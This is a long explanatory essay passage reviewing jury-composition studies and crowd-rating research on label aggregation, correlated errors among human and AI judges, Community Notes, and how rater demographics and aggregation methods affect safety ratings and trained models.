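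Elder, Karpowitz and Mendelberg analyzed transcripts from 407 six-person groups in *Race, Voice, and Authority in Discussion Groups* (2025). White members spoke for longer than other members, stated their own preferences more often, and were more likely to speak at pivotal moments. These gaps remained after the researchers controlled for education, income and the preferences members held before the discussion. When a member disagreed with the group, the others were more likely to take up that member's preference in what they said next if the member was White.

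Having a second person of colour in the group did not reduce the gap in participation. This counts against the common advice, which Sommers followed, to avoid having only one member of a minority. However, the two studies measured different things. Black jurors in Michigan introduced about as many facts as White jurors, and they became forepersons in five of the 15 mixed juries, matching their share of the members. Jurors can contribute plenty of facts and still say little about the verdict they want.

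People of colour more often mentioned fairness and the harm that companies had done to the plaintiffs, so when they spoke less, the group heard less about both. If dissenters of colour are right as often as White dissenters, a panel that listens to them less loses useful information. These experiments can't show how often that happens, because there are no right answers to compare the verdicts with.

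### Chance variation in real jury pools

Researchers can't assign people to real juries. In most American criminal trials, lawyers question a pool of potential jurors and may reject a limited number without giving a reason. A mixed jury may therefore reach a different verdict than a less mixed one because the case was different, or because one side had the better lawyer.

Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2010), in *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials*, avoided this problem by comparing pools instead of juries. They studied serious criminal cases in two Florida counties between 2000 and 2010. Each day, software with no information about the cases formed pools at random from the people who had reported for duty. The lawyers chose a jury of six and up to two alternates from each pool of about 27 people. Black people made up less than 5 per cent of eligible jurors, so 36 per cent of pools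 had no Black members, and few had more than two.

The table gives the share of defendants whom juries convicted of at least one charge, across 712 trials.

| Jury pool | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No Black members | 81% | 66% |
| At least one Black member | 71% | 73% |

When the jury pool included a Black person, the gap of 15 percentage points between conviction rates for Black and White defendants disappeared. Juries convicted a smaller share of Black defendants and a larger share of White ones, so the overall conviction rate hardly changed. It was 73 per cent with all-White pools and 72 per cent with the others, calculated from the study's counts. Looking only at the overall rate would therefore miss the effect of the pool's composition.

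Jurors of at least one race must have treated Black and White defendants differently, either by reading the evidence differently or by requiring more of it to convict one group. If Black jurors were simply more lenient, conviction rates should have fallen for both groups of defendants, but one rate fell and the other rose. Anwar and colleagues can't tell which jurors treated the groups differently. They also can't tell which pools produced more accurate verdicts, because they have no measure of how strong the evidence was. Accurate juries would convict Black and White defendants at equal rates only if the cases against both groups were equally strong.

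The pattern was clearest for drug and violent crimes. The effect for property crimes was not significant and, if anything, was in the opposite direction. These subgroups are small, but the results are a reason not to assume that a change in the jury pool affects every kind of case in the same way.

### How a person who never sits can affect the verdict

Only about a third of the Black people in the pool sat on a jury. Even in trials with at least one Black person in the pool, about 60 per cent of juries had no Black member. If Black people influenced verdicts only by sitting on the jury, their presence would have to shift the gap in conviction rates by more than 40 points in the trials with a Black juror to produce an average shift of 17 points.

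Anwar and colleagues propose that members of a jury pool can affect a verdict even without serving, because a lawyer uses up a rejection to remove them. Suppose a pool has ten members, numbered from 1 (least inclined to convict) to 10 (most inclined), and each side may reject two. The prosecution rejects 1 and 2, the defence rejects 9 and 10, and members 3 to 8 form the jury.

In another random draw, a Black person who is less inclined to convict than anyone else in the pool takes number 10's place. The prosecution rejects this person and number 1, and the defence rejects 8 and 9, which leaves a jury of members 2 to 7. Number 10 would not have served either, but the change has put number 2 on the jury in place of number 8. The jury is still all White, but it is less likely to convict because the new person was in the pool.

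The same process would make a jury harsher towards a White defendant if Black pool members were more inclined than others to convict him. Anwar and colleagues think this indirect effect is the more plausible explanation of their results, but they can't prove it. Alternatively, the Black jurors who sat may have had a very large effect, which a simple comparison of juries understates because of how lawyers choose jurors. Black jurors could have this effect through their own votes, or by changing how White jurors deliberate or how lawyers present the case.

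*Unequal Jury Representation and Its Consequences* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2021), a later study of Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, examined where about 300,000 potential jurors lived. Mostly White, high-income neighbourhoods supplied far more than their share of jurors. Most of this imbalance already existed in the jury pools, and the lawyers' choices added comparatively little. Reforming only the lawyers' selection of jurors would therefore leave most of the imbalance in place. The same could be true of a company that balances its panels but draws them from a lopsided pool.

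Juries drawn from pools with more people from the over-represented neighbourhoods convicted Black defendants more often and gave them longer sentences. Anwar and colleagues estimate that, in cases where a life sentence was possible, equal representation would halve Black defendants' median sentence and cut their chance of a life sentence by two-thirds. The estimate assumes that the additional jurors would behave like current jurors from the same neighbourhoods. The records don't include jurors' race, and the neighbourhoods also differ in income, education and many other ways, so race may be only part of the explanation.

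### Gender and other traits

Hoekstra and Street (2021), in *The Effect of Own-Gender Jurors on Conviction Rates*, used an even finer source of chance variation. In two other Florida counties, a computer also randomly assigns the order in which lawyers consider the pool members. In a pool of 30, the first person has a 38 per cent chance of sitting on the jury and the last has a 2 per cent chance. Hoekstra and Street could therefore use this order, which was set before the lawyers rejected anyone, to calculate how many women to expect on each jury.

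Across 1,481 cases, defendants did no better on average with more jurors of their own gender. The results rule out an effect even a third as large as the one for race in the earlier Florida study. The exception was drug charges, where one more expected juror of the defendant's gender reduced the conviction rate by about 30 percentage points, mainly because juries with more women convicted fewer women.

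The effect appeared in only one of four types of crime, so it could be a coincidence. It remained significant after Hoekstra and Street corrected for the number of categories they had tested, but in the most demanding version of their analysis, randomly reshuffling the jurors' genders produced a result at least as extreme about 7 per cent of the time. The size of this effect is therefore less certain than the finding that there was no large effect overall.

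These mixed results are typical. Karpowitz and colleagues reviewed earlier research and report that jurors' demographic traits tend to have "weak and inconsistent effects". Race matters more than other traits, but its effect depends on the type of crime, the victim's race and the judge's instructions, among other things. The effect sometimes even reverses, as when the evidence is strong and majority-Black juries are harsher on Black defendants than on White ones, relative to majority-White juries.

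### When nobody knows the right verdict

A study can show that changing the jury changes the verdict without showing which verdict was right. Sommers counted false statements, and Bergold and Kovera varied the strength of the case, but these measures only partly substitute for knowing whether the defendant committed the crime, since a jury can get the facts of the case right and still convict an innocent person.

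*Unreliable Verdicts* (2025), by the Equal Justice Initiative (EJI), an American legal advocacy organisation, identifies dozens of innocent people whom juries with few or no Black members sentenced to death. To show that such juries make more errors than mixed ones, EJI would need the error rates of both. If most juries in death-penalty cases have few Black members, most wrongful convictions in those cases will come from such juries even if mixed juries are wrong just as often. Records of jurors' race are also missing for some of the cases.

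Researchers can test for bias without knowing who is guilty by changing what jurors know about the defendant. Hoekstra, Oh and Tangvatcharapong (2025), in *Are Juries Racially Discriminatory?*, did this for grand juries, which decide whether a case should go ahead. Grand jurors don't see a defendant's race directly, but they see names, some of which are much more common among Black people. The researchers ran five tests and found no discrimination against Black defendants in any of them. They estimate that racial bias explains at most 0.3 per cent of the gap between Black and White felony conviction rates.

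Differences in setting may explain why this result seems to conflict with the gap in Florida. The Florida gap appeared with all-White jury pools, whereas the grand juries came from a representative cross-section of the public. Trial jurors also sit in the same room as the defendant, and a name on a page may be too weak a cue to produce the same reaction. Raters of AI outputs usually have even weaker cues, since most of what they read reveals nothing about anyone's race.

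### Raters who never meet

Raters who work alone don't know who else is on their panel, so a company that mixes its panels should expect a smaller effect than Sommers found. If the White jurors had not reacted to who else was present, mixing would have lowered the average number of guilty votes from 3.0 to about 2.5, rather than to the 1.8 he found. This is a rough estimate, because the Black jurors could see the group too and might have voted differently alone.

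Working alone prevents the unequal influence that Elder and colleagues found in discussions, because each rating counts once, however little the rater would have said in a meeting. But a majority vote can still override dissenters, who also lose the chance to persuade anybody. A company that wants its raters to exchange reasons could let them talk and then collect private ratings instead of asking for a consensus. In the experiment that Karpowitz and colleagues analysed, the minority's influence showed in private opinions but not in unanimous verdicts.

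The indirect effect in the Florida pools can occur even if people never meet. If a company always drops its two strictest and two most lenient raters, it will drop an unusually strict recruit and keep a slightly less strict rater it would otherwise have dropped. Its ratings would then change, but it could not trace the change to any new member of the panel.

Companies can also run tests that courts can't. They can send the same output to many panels, or change the apparent race or gender of a user in a prompt while keeping everything else the same. For some outputs they already know the correct answer, so they can check which panels were right.

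## Crowd labels that can be checked against known answers

Companies mostly use raters on items whose answers they don't know, so they often have to decide which raters to trust from the labels alone. Researchers can test ways of doing this on items with known answers, such as scans of patients whose later health is on record. These tests show more directly than jury studies when agreement is a sign that raters are right.

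### Inferring reliability from agreement

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) proposed the classic method for estimating observers' error rates when the true answers are unknown. They developed it for doctors who had taken histories from the same patients.

The method usually starts by treating the majority label on each item as correct. It then estimates each rater's error rates by comparing their labels with these provisional answers, and uses those rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer, giving more weight to raters who seem reliable. It then re-estimates the error rates from the new probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

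This can overrule a majority. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example that translates easily to safety ratings. Suppose 20 per cent of answers are unsafe, and two raters call an answer unsafe while a third calls it safe. The first rater flags 75 per cent of unsafe answers but also 40 per cent of safe ones. The second flags 65 and 30 per cent, and the third 90 and 20 per cent. The probability of these three labels is 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1, or 0.049, for an unsafe answer and 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.096, for a safe one. Since safe answers are also four times as common, this answer has only an 11 per cent chance of being unsafe.

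Passonneau and Carpenter applied the method to crowdworkers' labels for the meanings of 45 words. Most of the labels it produced had high estimated certainty, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly, and collecting the data cost less than half as much as the conventional approach. But the certainty estimates are only as reliable as the method's main assumption, that raters make mistakes independently of one another once the true answer is fixed.

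Suppose five raters judge ten claims, four of which concern drug interactions. Raters A, B and C look up drug interactions on the same outdated website and get all four of those claims wrong, but the other six right. D and E work independently and get every drug claim right, but each gets a different one of the other six wrong. The table's last column comes from a simplified version of the method that gives each rater a single accuracy.

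| Rater | Drug claims right | Other claims right | True accuracy | Inferred accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C (each) | 0 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 60% | 100% |
| D | 4 of 4 | 5 of 6 | 90% | 50% |
| E | 4 of 4 | 5 of 6 | 90% | 50% |

A, B and C form the majority on every claim, so they match every provisional answer. D and E match only half of them, which is no better than chance. The method therefore gives no weight to D and E, keeps the majority's answers and stops. It assigns full confidence to all ten answers, although four are wrong.

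A better starting point would not reliably solve the problem. If the procedure started from the true answers, it would identify D and E as the reliable raters. But the method scores explanations by how probable they make the observed labels, and these labels are about 150,000 times as probable if A, B and C are always right. Independent raters who often made mistakes would almost never agree on all ten claims. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) describes the method as "a popularity contest for labels".

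Real raters also share mistakes. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a project in which annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-recognise names. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* cites research by Burnap and colleagues (2015), which found that crowds evaluating engineering designs included clusters of people who were consistently wrong, as well as experts.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested AI judges on pairs of answers with trusted labels. Three leading models from different companies were each 91 to 93 per cent accurate, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that methods of combining labels that assume judges are independent can keep making errors no matter how many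 judges take part, even if each judge is better than chance.

Adding less similar judges doesn't always help, though. When Hossain and colleagues added eight models, many of them weaker, to the panel of three, the effective number of judges rose from 1.4 to 3.8. The majority's accuracy fell from 93.3 to 91.5 per cent on one set of 400 pairs, but rose from 68.0 to 71.3 per cent on 300 pairs that the three leading models found much harder. Both changes are small enough that they could be due to chance. They fit the earlier calculations, in which an accurate but similar panel could beat a mixed one.

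Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share. The set must include the kind of item that judges get wrong together. If a company knew the answers only to the six ordinary claims in the example, A, B and C would each score six out of six and D and E would each score five, so the check would confirm the wrong ranking.

### Raters who agree with others

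Despite this weakness, a rater who agrees with others is often a good one. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, explain why with a short calculation. On a question with two possible answers, two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong. Suppose a typical rater is right 70 per cent of the time and raters' errors are independent. A rater who is right 80 per cent of the time will agree with the typical rater on 62 per cent of items (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3), while one who is right 60 per cent of the time will agree on only 54 per cent.

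Agreement with the colleague identifies the better rater only if the colleague is right more often than wrong. If the colleague is right only 40 per cent of the time, the better rater agrees with them on 44 per cent of items and the worse rater on 48 per cent, so the worse rater looks better.

Kurvers and colleagues tested the idea on four sets of judgments with known answers. They compared each rater's average agreement with all the others to that rater's accuracy.

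| Task | Raters | Items | Correlation of agreement with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer scans | 101 radiologists | 155 | 0.56 |
| Images of skin lesions | 40 dermatologists | 108 | 0.83 |
| Forecasts of world events | 90 forecasters | 94 | 0.84 |
| Which of two cities is larger | 99 people | 1,000 | 0.84 |

Good raters gave similar judgments, while poor raters made many different kinds of errors. About 20 to 30 judgments per person were enough to pick raters who did better than average on new items. When the members of a three-person panel agreed more, their majority judgments were also more accurate.

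This is the strongest evidence that similar judgments can be a good sign. It doesn't show that shared errors help, because agreement can come from either accuracy or error correlation. If two raters are each right with probability p, the share of items on which they agree is

p² + (1 − p)² + 2p(1 − p) × rho.

Two raters will agree on 82 per cent of items if each is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are uncorrelated (a rho of zero), or if each is right only 70 per cent of the time and rho is 0.57. Raters in the four datasets differed substantially in accuracy, and this seems to have mattered more than any differences in how far they shared errors. The study didn't examine whether raters with similar backgrounds agreed more.

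The five raters judging drug claims show how selecting for agreement can fail. Their average accuracy is 72 per cent, well above one half. But A, B and C each agree with the other four raters 75 per cent of the time on average, compared with 57.5 per cent for D and E, so a company that selected for agreement would choose the three worse raters. Kurvers and colleagues acknowledge that their result can fail when some subgroups share errors more than others, although they saw no sign of this in their data.

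They also found no link between agreement and accuracy on items that most raters got wrong. Selecting raters for agreement therefore improves the panel overall but doesn't make it better at catching the crowd's mistakes. If those mistakes include dangerous medical answers, a higher average score may not make the panel much safer to rely on.

Choosing raters by confidence has a similar drawback. Shirasuna and Honda (2023), in *Can individual subjective confidence in training questions predict group performance*, simulated panels using answers that about 300 people in Japan gave to questions about cities. People who were confident about one question tended to make similar judgments on others. Panels of confident people usually did well, but their accuracy sometimes fell sharply on new questions, especially when members were chosen by their confidence on a single question.

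### Checking news with small crowds

Rating a model's factual claims is much like fact-checking, which crowds have done fairly well. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, used 207 articles that Facebook's software had picked as candidates for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article. In addition, 1,128 Americans from a crowdwork platform each rated 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening lines. Half also saw the publisher's name. Allen and colleagues then averaged the ratings of politically balanced crowds of different sizes.

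The three professional fact-checkers put an article in the same category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) only 49 per cent of the time, and the correlation between any two fact-checkers' accuracy scores averaged 0.62. When people could see the publisher, the scores from a crowd of eight had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average score, and those from a crowd of 22 had a correlation of 0.66. Allen and colleagues conclude that a small, balanced crowd can match professional fact-checkers.

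The comparison favors the crowd because an average of three scores contains less individual error than a single score, so it is easier to correlate with. By the standard formula for averages, a fourth fact-checker of the same quality would correlate at about 0.72 with the average of the first three. The average score of four journalists who checked the same articles correlated at 0.81 with the fact-checkers' average. A crowd of 22 is therefore probably a little less accurate than one additional professional, but it is much cheaper, since ten ratings cost about 90 cents per article.

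Crowds did better on articles where the professional fact-checkers agreed. Given one true article and one that was not, a crowd of 26 rated the true one higher 90 to 92 per cent of the time if the fact-checkers were unanimous, and 74 to 78 per cent if they were not. Crowds did even better on an older set of headlines that researchers had chosen by hand, which suggests that tests with hand-picked examples can make the task look too easy.

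Political balance added little accuracy. Crowds of Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than crowds of Republicans did, but not significantly more than balanced crowds. Choosing only people who knew more about politics or scored higher on a test of reflective thinking also brought no significant gain in a crowd of 26. It did cut the number of people needed to match the level of agreement between fact-checkers by about half. Allen and colleagues found no benefit from mixing analytical and intuitive thinkers, whereas Keck and Tang did in their experiments on dates and football.

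All these comparisons treat the fact-checkers' opinions as the standard. If fact-checkers lean towards the Democrats, as many Republicans believe, Democratic raters would agree with them more for that reason alone. Balance may matter more for trust than for accuracy, because it is hard to accuse a balanced crowd of favouring one party.

The Wikipedia study by Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues found a clearer advantage for political mixing, but among people who wrote articles together. It inferred editors' politics from how much they had contributed to liberal and conservative articles. The advantage was clearest on political subjects, and balanced teams also had longer debates on the articles' discussion pages. The study based its measure of quality on Wikipedia's own grading scale, which reflects factors such as coverage, sourcing and structure. A high grade suggests that an article is thorough,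 but doesn't mean anyone has checked every claim.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social network X, accounts for political differences between raters when it combines their ratings. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate how helpful each note is. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026), a simple majority decided which notes were helpful until March 2022, when the platform adopted a "bridging" rule that gives more weight to agreement between raters with different points of view.

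The rule infers these points of view from people's past ratings, so it doesn't need to know anyone's party, age or nationality. In simplified form, it treats each rating as

rating = note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant).

Viewpoint and slant can be positive or negative. An algorithm finds the values that best fit all the ratings, and a note's status depends mainly on its helpfulness term. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) explains that a note needs positive ratings that people's partisan tendencies don't predict.

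Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 20 have a viewpoint of −1. Note X is found helpful by 90 per cent of the larger group and 10 per cent of the smaller group, or 74 per cent of all raters. Solving 0.9 = helpfulness + slant and 0.1 = helpfulness − slant gives a helpfulness of 0.5 and a slant of 0.4. Note Y is found helpful by 70 per cent of each group, so its helpfulness is 0.7 and its slant is 0. The bridging rule therefore favours Y, even though X would win a majority vote.

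Dawid and Skene's method gave A, B and C more weight because they always agreed, whereas a bridging rule gives less weight to agreement among people who usually agree. In a larger pool that split over drug claims in the same way, the bridging rule would probably reach no verdict on those claims. This would avoid the four errors but also lose the four correct answers that D and E had found. The rule also cannot catch a mistake that both sides make.

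The notes that Community Notes publishes seem to be mostly accurate, at least on some subjects. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system, cite a study by a different Allen and colleagues, which found that 97 per cent of the notes it examined about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. There is plenty of good evidence to cite about vaccines, so accuracy could be lower on breaking news.

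Coverage is much weaker. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined posts that users had asked Grok, an AI model available on X, to verify. Published notes appeared on 7.0 per cent of the posts Grok labelled inaccurate and 1.6 per cent of those it labelled accurate. If Grok's labels are a fair guide, volunteers tended to pick inaccurate posts over accurate ones, but most inaccurate posts had no published note.

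Many notes go unpublished partly because raters often fail to agree. Miller and colleagues report that, among human-written notes with at least ten ratings or a verdict, raters found 10.4 per cent helpful and 9.0 per cent unhelpful, leaving about four in five undecided. The bridging rule is not responsible for all the unpublished notes, however, because some lack ratings. Of all undecided notes, 54 per cent had fewer than ten, effectively the minimum for publication. AI programs now write notes too, helping to increase the number published, but people still decide which ones appear.

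Notes also arrive late. In *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), a study of about 30,000 notes on health, the median time from a misleading post to its first note was 10.4 hours, and a verdict took another 7.2 hours. Newer figures in *Better with Experience* (2026) are 6.1 to 7.1 hours for the first note and another 6.4 to 7.3 for the verdict. The two datasets may not be directly comparable, but they suggest that people now write notes faster, while the wait for agreement has hardly changed. According to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), reaching agreement across viewpoints may take longer than the period in which most misinformation spreads. Later ratings can also remove a published note, according to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026).

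An AI company could avoid some of these delays by assigning each item to raters from both sides. On X, volunteers choose what to rate, and research cited in *Trust the crowd* found that crowdsourced fact-checkers more often check claims by people with opposing views. Allen and colleagues also warned that letting people choose makes a system more vulnerable to coordinated attacks. Assigning raters would give every item enough ratings, but it would not settle items the two sides still disagree on.

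## Safety and preference ratings where raters' values differ

People can agree on all the facts about an output and still disagree about whether it is harmful. Suppose a model writes a joke about a religious minority, and 30 out of 100 raters call it harmful. The company has no right answer to check the ratings against, so it can't count the raters' errors or calculate how correlated those errors are.

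If the company names the population whose opinion it wants, it can instead check how closely its panel's ratings match that opinion. For example, if 35 per cent of American adults would call the joke harmful and 30 per cent of the panel do, the panel is five percentage points off. The company can also ask the same people again a month later to see whether their answers are stable. And it can look for harms that the overall verdict misses. If ten of the 100 raters belong to the minority the joke is about, and seven of them call it harmful, compared with 23 of the other 90, the majority verdict of "safe" contradicts most of the minority raters.

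A panel that represents the general population well may be bad at finding such harms. Ten people drawn at random from this crowd would include one member of the minority on average, and often none.

### Datasets that record who rated what

To compare groups, researchers need to know who gave each rating. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes an early collection that records this, built from conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into giving unsafe answers. In one part, 123 Americans each judged the same 350 conversations. The researchers aimed for equal numbers in 12 combinations of age and race, and later dropped 19 raters for poor work. Raters answered 16 questions about each conversation, covering harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, and a single "yes" counted as a rating of "unsafe". In the other part, 173 people in the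 United States and India rated 990 conversations, each of which received 60 to 70 ratings.

An in-house expert also labelled each of the 350 conversations. The expert and the majority of the crowd disagreed on 34 per cent of them, and in most of these (30 per cent of all conversations) the expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe". The experts also write the rating guidelines, so the gap shows how far the crowd's judgments were from company policy. In Coyne's terms, the experts extended the designers' judgment while the crowd gave evidence of what people think, and neither set of labels can be treated as the correct answers for scoring the other.

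Aroyo and colleagues also compared agreement within racial groups, and which group agreed most depended on the measure. Latino raters had the highest inter-rater reliability, which normally discounts agreement expected by chance. White raters were the most likely to give their own group's most popular answer. A group that calls nearly everything safe would score high on the second measure even if its members never agreed about which conversations were unsafe.

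*ModelCitizens* (2025) looked more directly for harms that outsiders miss, comparing toxicity ratings by members of the group that a text was about with ratings by everyone else. Outsiders more often underestimated the harm in content about Asian people. For content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than members of those groups did. If a company adds members of a targeted group to its panel, they may therefore not flag more content than outsiders do.

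*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) records people's preferences along with their personal details. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, all now obsolete. Each person started a conversation on a subject of their choice and rated answers from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers asked people to spend some conversations on their values or on controversial subjects, where disagreement was most likely.

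The ranking of the models changed with the raters. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. But rankings based on 100 people picked at random also varied widely, so some of these shifts may be chance. And because people usually rated answers to their own questions, a difference between two groups could reflect what they asked about as well as what they liked. Kirk and colleagues reduced this problem by balancing the types of conversation but couldn't remove it.

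*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* introduced the Community Alignment dataset in 2025. Its 3,603 raters made 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them in languages other than English. The dataset makes it easier to separate differences between raters from differences between questions, since at least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts and the median rater completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM.

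For the same project, 15,000 people in representative samples from the five countries chose between answers that expressed different values. The answers ranged from traditional to secular and from stressing security to stressing self-expression. In every country, a substantial share of people favoured each combination of these values. Balancing a pool of raters by nationality would therefore not guarantee a balance of values, and a pool from one country could still hold a wide range of values.

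*PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset of prompts rated for harmfulness, finds that the ratings depend jointly on the prompt and the rater. However, all its raters live in the United States and all its prompts are in English.

### Group averages and individual raters

Two groups can differ on average while their members remain hard to tell apart. Suppose 60 per cent of women and 45 per cent of men would call a certain answer unsafe. Someone who has to guess individual ratings in an evenly mixed pool, and always guesses "unsafe", will be right 52.5 per cent of the time. Guessing "unsafe" for women and "safe" for men raises this only to 57.5 per cent. In statistical terms, sex explains about 2 per cent of the variance in ratings:

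0.075² / (0.525 × 0.475) = 0.023.

Here 0.075 is the distance of each group from the overall share of 0.525.

The same difference can still decide a panel's verdict. A majority of five randomly chosen women will call the answer unsafe 68 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for five men. For panels of 25, the figures are 85 and 31 per cent. A trait that barely predicts one person's rating can therefore matter a lot if a company draws whole panels from one group, at least on items where opinion is closely divided.

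The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what holds for a group on average also holds for its individual members. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested how much group membership adds to a prediction that already uses a person's other ratings. The data were 111,780 judgments by 5,002 Americans on whether online comments were toxic. The basic model learned to predict each rater separately. A second version added a component shared by everyone with the same sex, age group, education or sexual orientation. A third version, the control, had the same shared component but assigned people to groups at random.

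The researchers scored the predictions with macro F1, which is 100 for perfect predictions and gives equal weight to "toxic" and "non-toxic". For women, the basic model scored 62.2, the model with real groups 62.3 and the model with random groups 62.4. For men, the scores were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6, in the same order. None of the differences was statistically significant for any of the four traits, so the researchers found no benefit from using people's real groups instead of random ones.

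This is strong evidence that demographics add little to what a company already knows about an experienced rater. But the company has no earlier ratings from a new recruit. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied both cases in *Beyond Demographics*. They trained a language model on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people, including the DICES safety ratings and judgments of offensiveness, politeness, intimacy and sentiment. When the training data included other ratings by the same people, their age, sex, race and education improved the model's predictions somewhat, but an identifying number for each person improved them much more. For people with no ratings in the training data, demographics made almost no difference.

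The gains for familiar raters came mostly from people whose combination of traits was unique in the data. If only one rater is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a degree, that description identifies her, and the model can use it to learn how she rates without learning anything about women or Hispanic people. Raters with a common combination of traits showed little or no gain.

Many earlier studies found differences between groups, perhaps partly because of how they treated repeated ratings from the same person. One offensiveness dataset contains 13,036 ratings from only 262 people. If a few of the strictest raters happen to be women, their ratings can look like hundreds of separate pieces of evidence that women are stricter. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed these data with a model that accounts for how strict each rater is and how offensive each comment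 is in general. No demographic trait then had a clear effect by itself, although an earlier analysis had found several. The same was true of a hate speech dataset. Their method shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero, so it could have missed weak ones.

Some combinations of traits and content did have clear effects. In the offensiveness data, hateful words influenced older raters more than younger ones. In the hate speech data, older conservatives tended to give lower ratings than younger conservatives, while the pattern was reversed among liberals. An analysis of age alone can miss these effects because they can offset each other.

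A group difference can also be large without explaining much of the overall variation. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) reports that the odds of a Black rater labelling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those of a White rater, but that 92 per cent of the variance in labels came from differences between tweets. At that odds ratio, if a White rater has a 20 per cent probability of labelling a borderline tweet sexist, a Black rater has a 58 per cent probability. A probability of 1 per cent rises only to 5 per cent, and one of 99 per cent rises to 99.8. When most items are clear cases, raters from both groups will usually agree, and the difference will show only on the few ambiguous items.

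The evidence is mixed. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) used the same toxicity data as the 2023 study but gave its model combinations of traits instead of single traits, and found that the combinations contributed substantially. This fits with the combined effects of age and politics, but combinations can also identify individual raters, so the most informative test is whether the gain persists for raters the model has not seen. Fleisig and colleagues also found in 2023 that demographics predicted ratings better than rater ID numbers did, a conflicting result that Orlikowski and colleagues discuss. The toxicity data covered comments of every kind, and group differences may be larger when the content is about the raters' own groups.

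These studies suggest that a company can't get raters with a range of values just by filling demographic quotas. Asking raters about their values directly may work better. Maurer and colleagues randomly split the 4,309 raters of a cross-cultural dataset into two halves and analysed each separately. How much raters cared about protecting the vulnerable was the only personal characteristic that had a clear effect by itself in both halves. Demographic quotas are still useful for items about a particular group, and when the company has promised to consult that group.

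### What pool composition does to a model

Differences between raters matter to users only if they change which model users receive. Kirk and colleagues simulated a simple case in which a sample of people picks one existing model for everyone by average rating. In the American data, samples of 100 men tended to pick models that suited the population less well than those picked by representative samples of 100. Samples of 100 White people picked models that suited the population slightly better than the representative samples' picks. A company that looked only at average satisfaction would therefore have preferred the all-White samples, even though their picks suited people who were not White less well.

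Even the most popular model was a participant's favourite only 45 per cent of the time when it appeared alongside three others, so widening the pool of raters can't make one model suit everyone.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, went further and trained models on feedback from different groups. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to prompts about gender, generated by a model without safety filtering, on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Men found the answers less toxic than women did. Conservatives found them more emotionally aware than liberals did, as did Black participants compared with White participants. Members of the same group also disagreed widely, with a Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity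 of only 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men.

The researchers then trained seven small models, each in several versions, on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results. On average across the seven models, training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on White people's instead of Black people's raised it by 0.046. Ali and colleagues describe these as changes of about three to five percentage points.

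This is direct evidence that a pool's composition can affect the trained model, even though members of each group disagreed widely among themselves. It doesn't show which pool produced the better model, because GPT-4o-mini scored every version by one standard of emotional awareness, and the groups' standards differed. Its scores matched those of human experts 85 per cent of the time, but conservatives or Black users might not prefer the versions it scored higher. To find out, researchers would have to ask people from each group to judge the finished models.

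The method of combining ratings had a larger effect than the choice of group. The table shows how much each method reduced toxicity compared with the untrained models.

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | 0.229 |
| Majority vote for each answer | 0.158 |
| One person's rating for each answer | 0.146 |
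| Only answers on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Switching from a majority vote to an average gained 0.071, twice the difference between women's and men's ratings. This may be because an average can register a single strong objection, which a majority vote ignores. The amount of training data is a less likely explanation, because both methods reduce several ratings to one. Majority voting was also at a disadvantage in this experiment, since three people using a five-point scale will often give three different ratings. Training only on answers that raters scored unanimously did worst, probably in part because raters disagreed on about 85 per cent of answers, which left few to train on.

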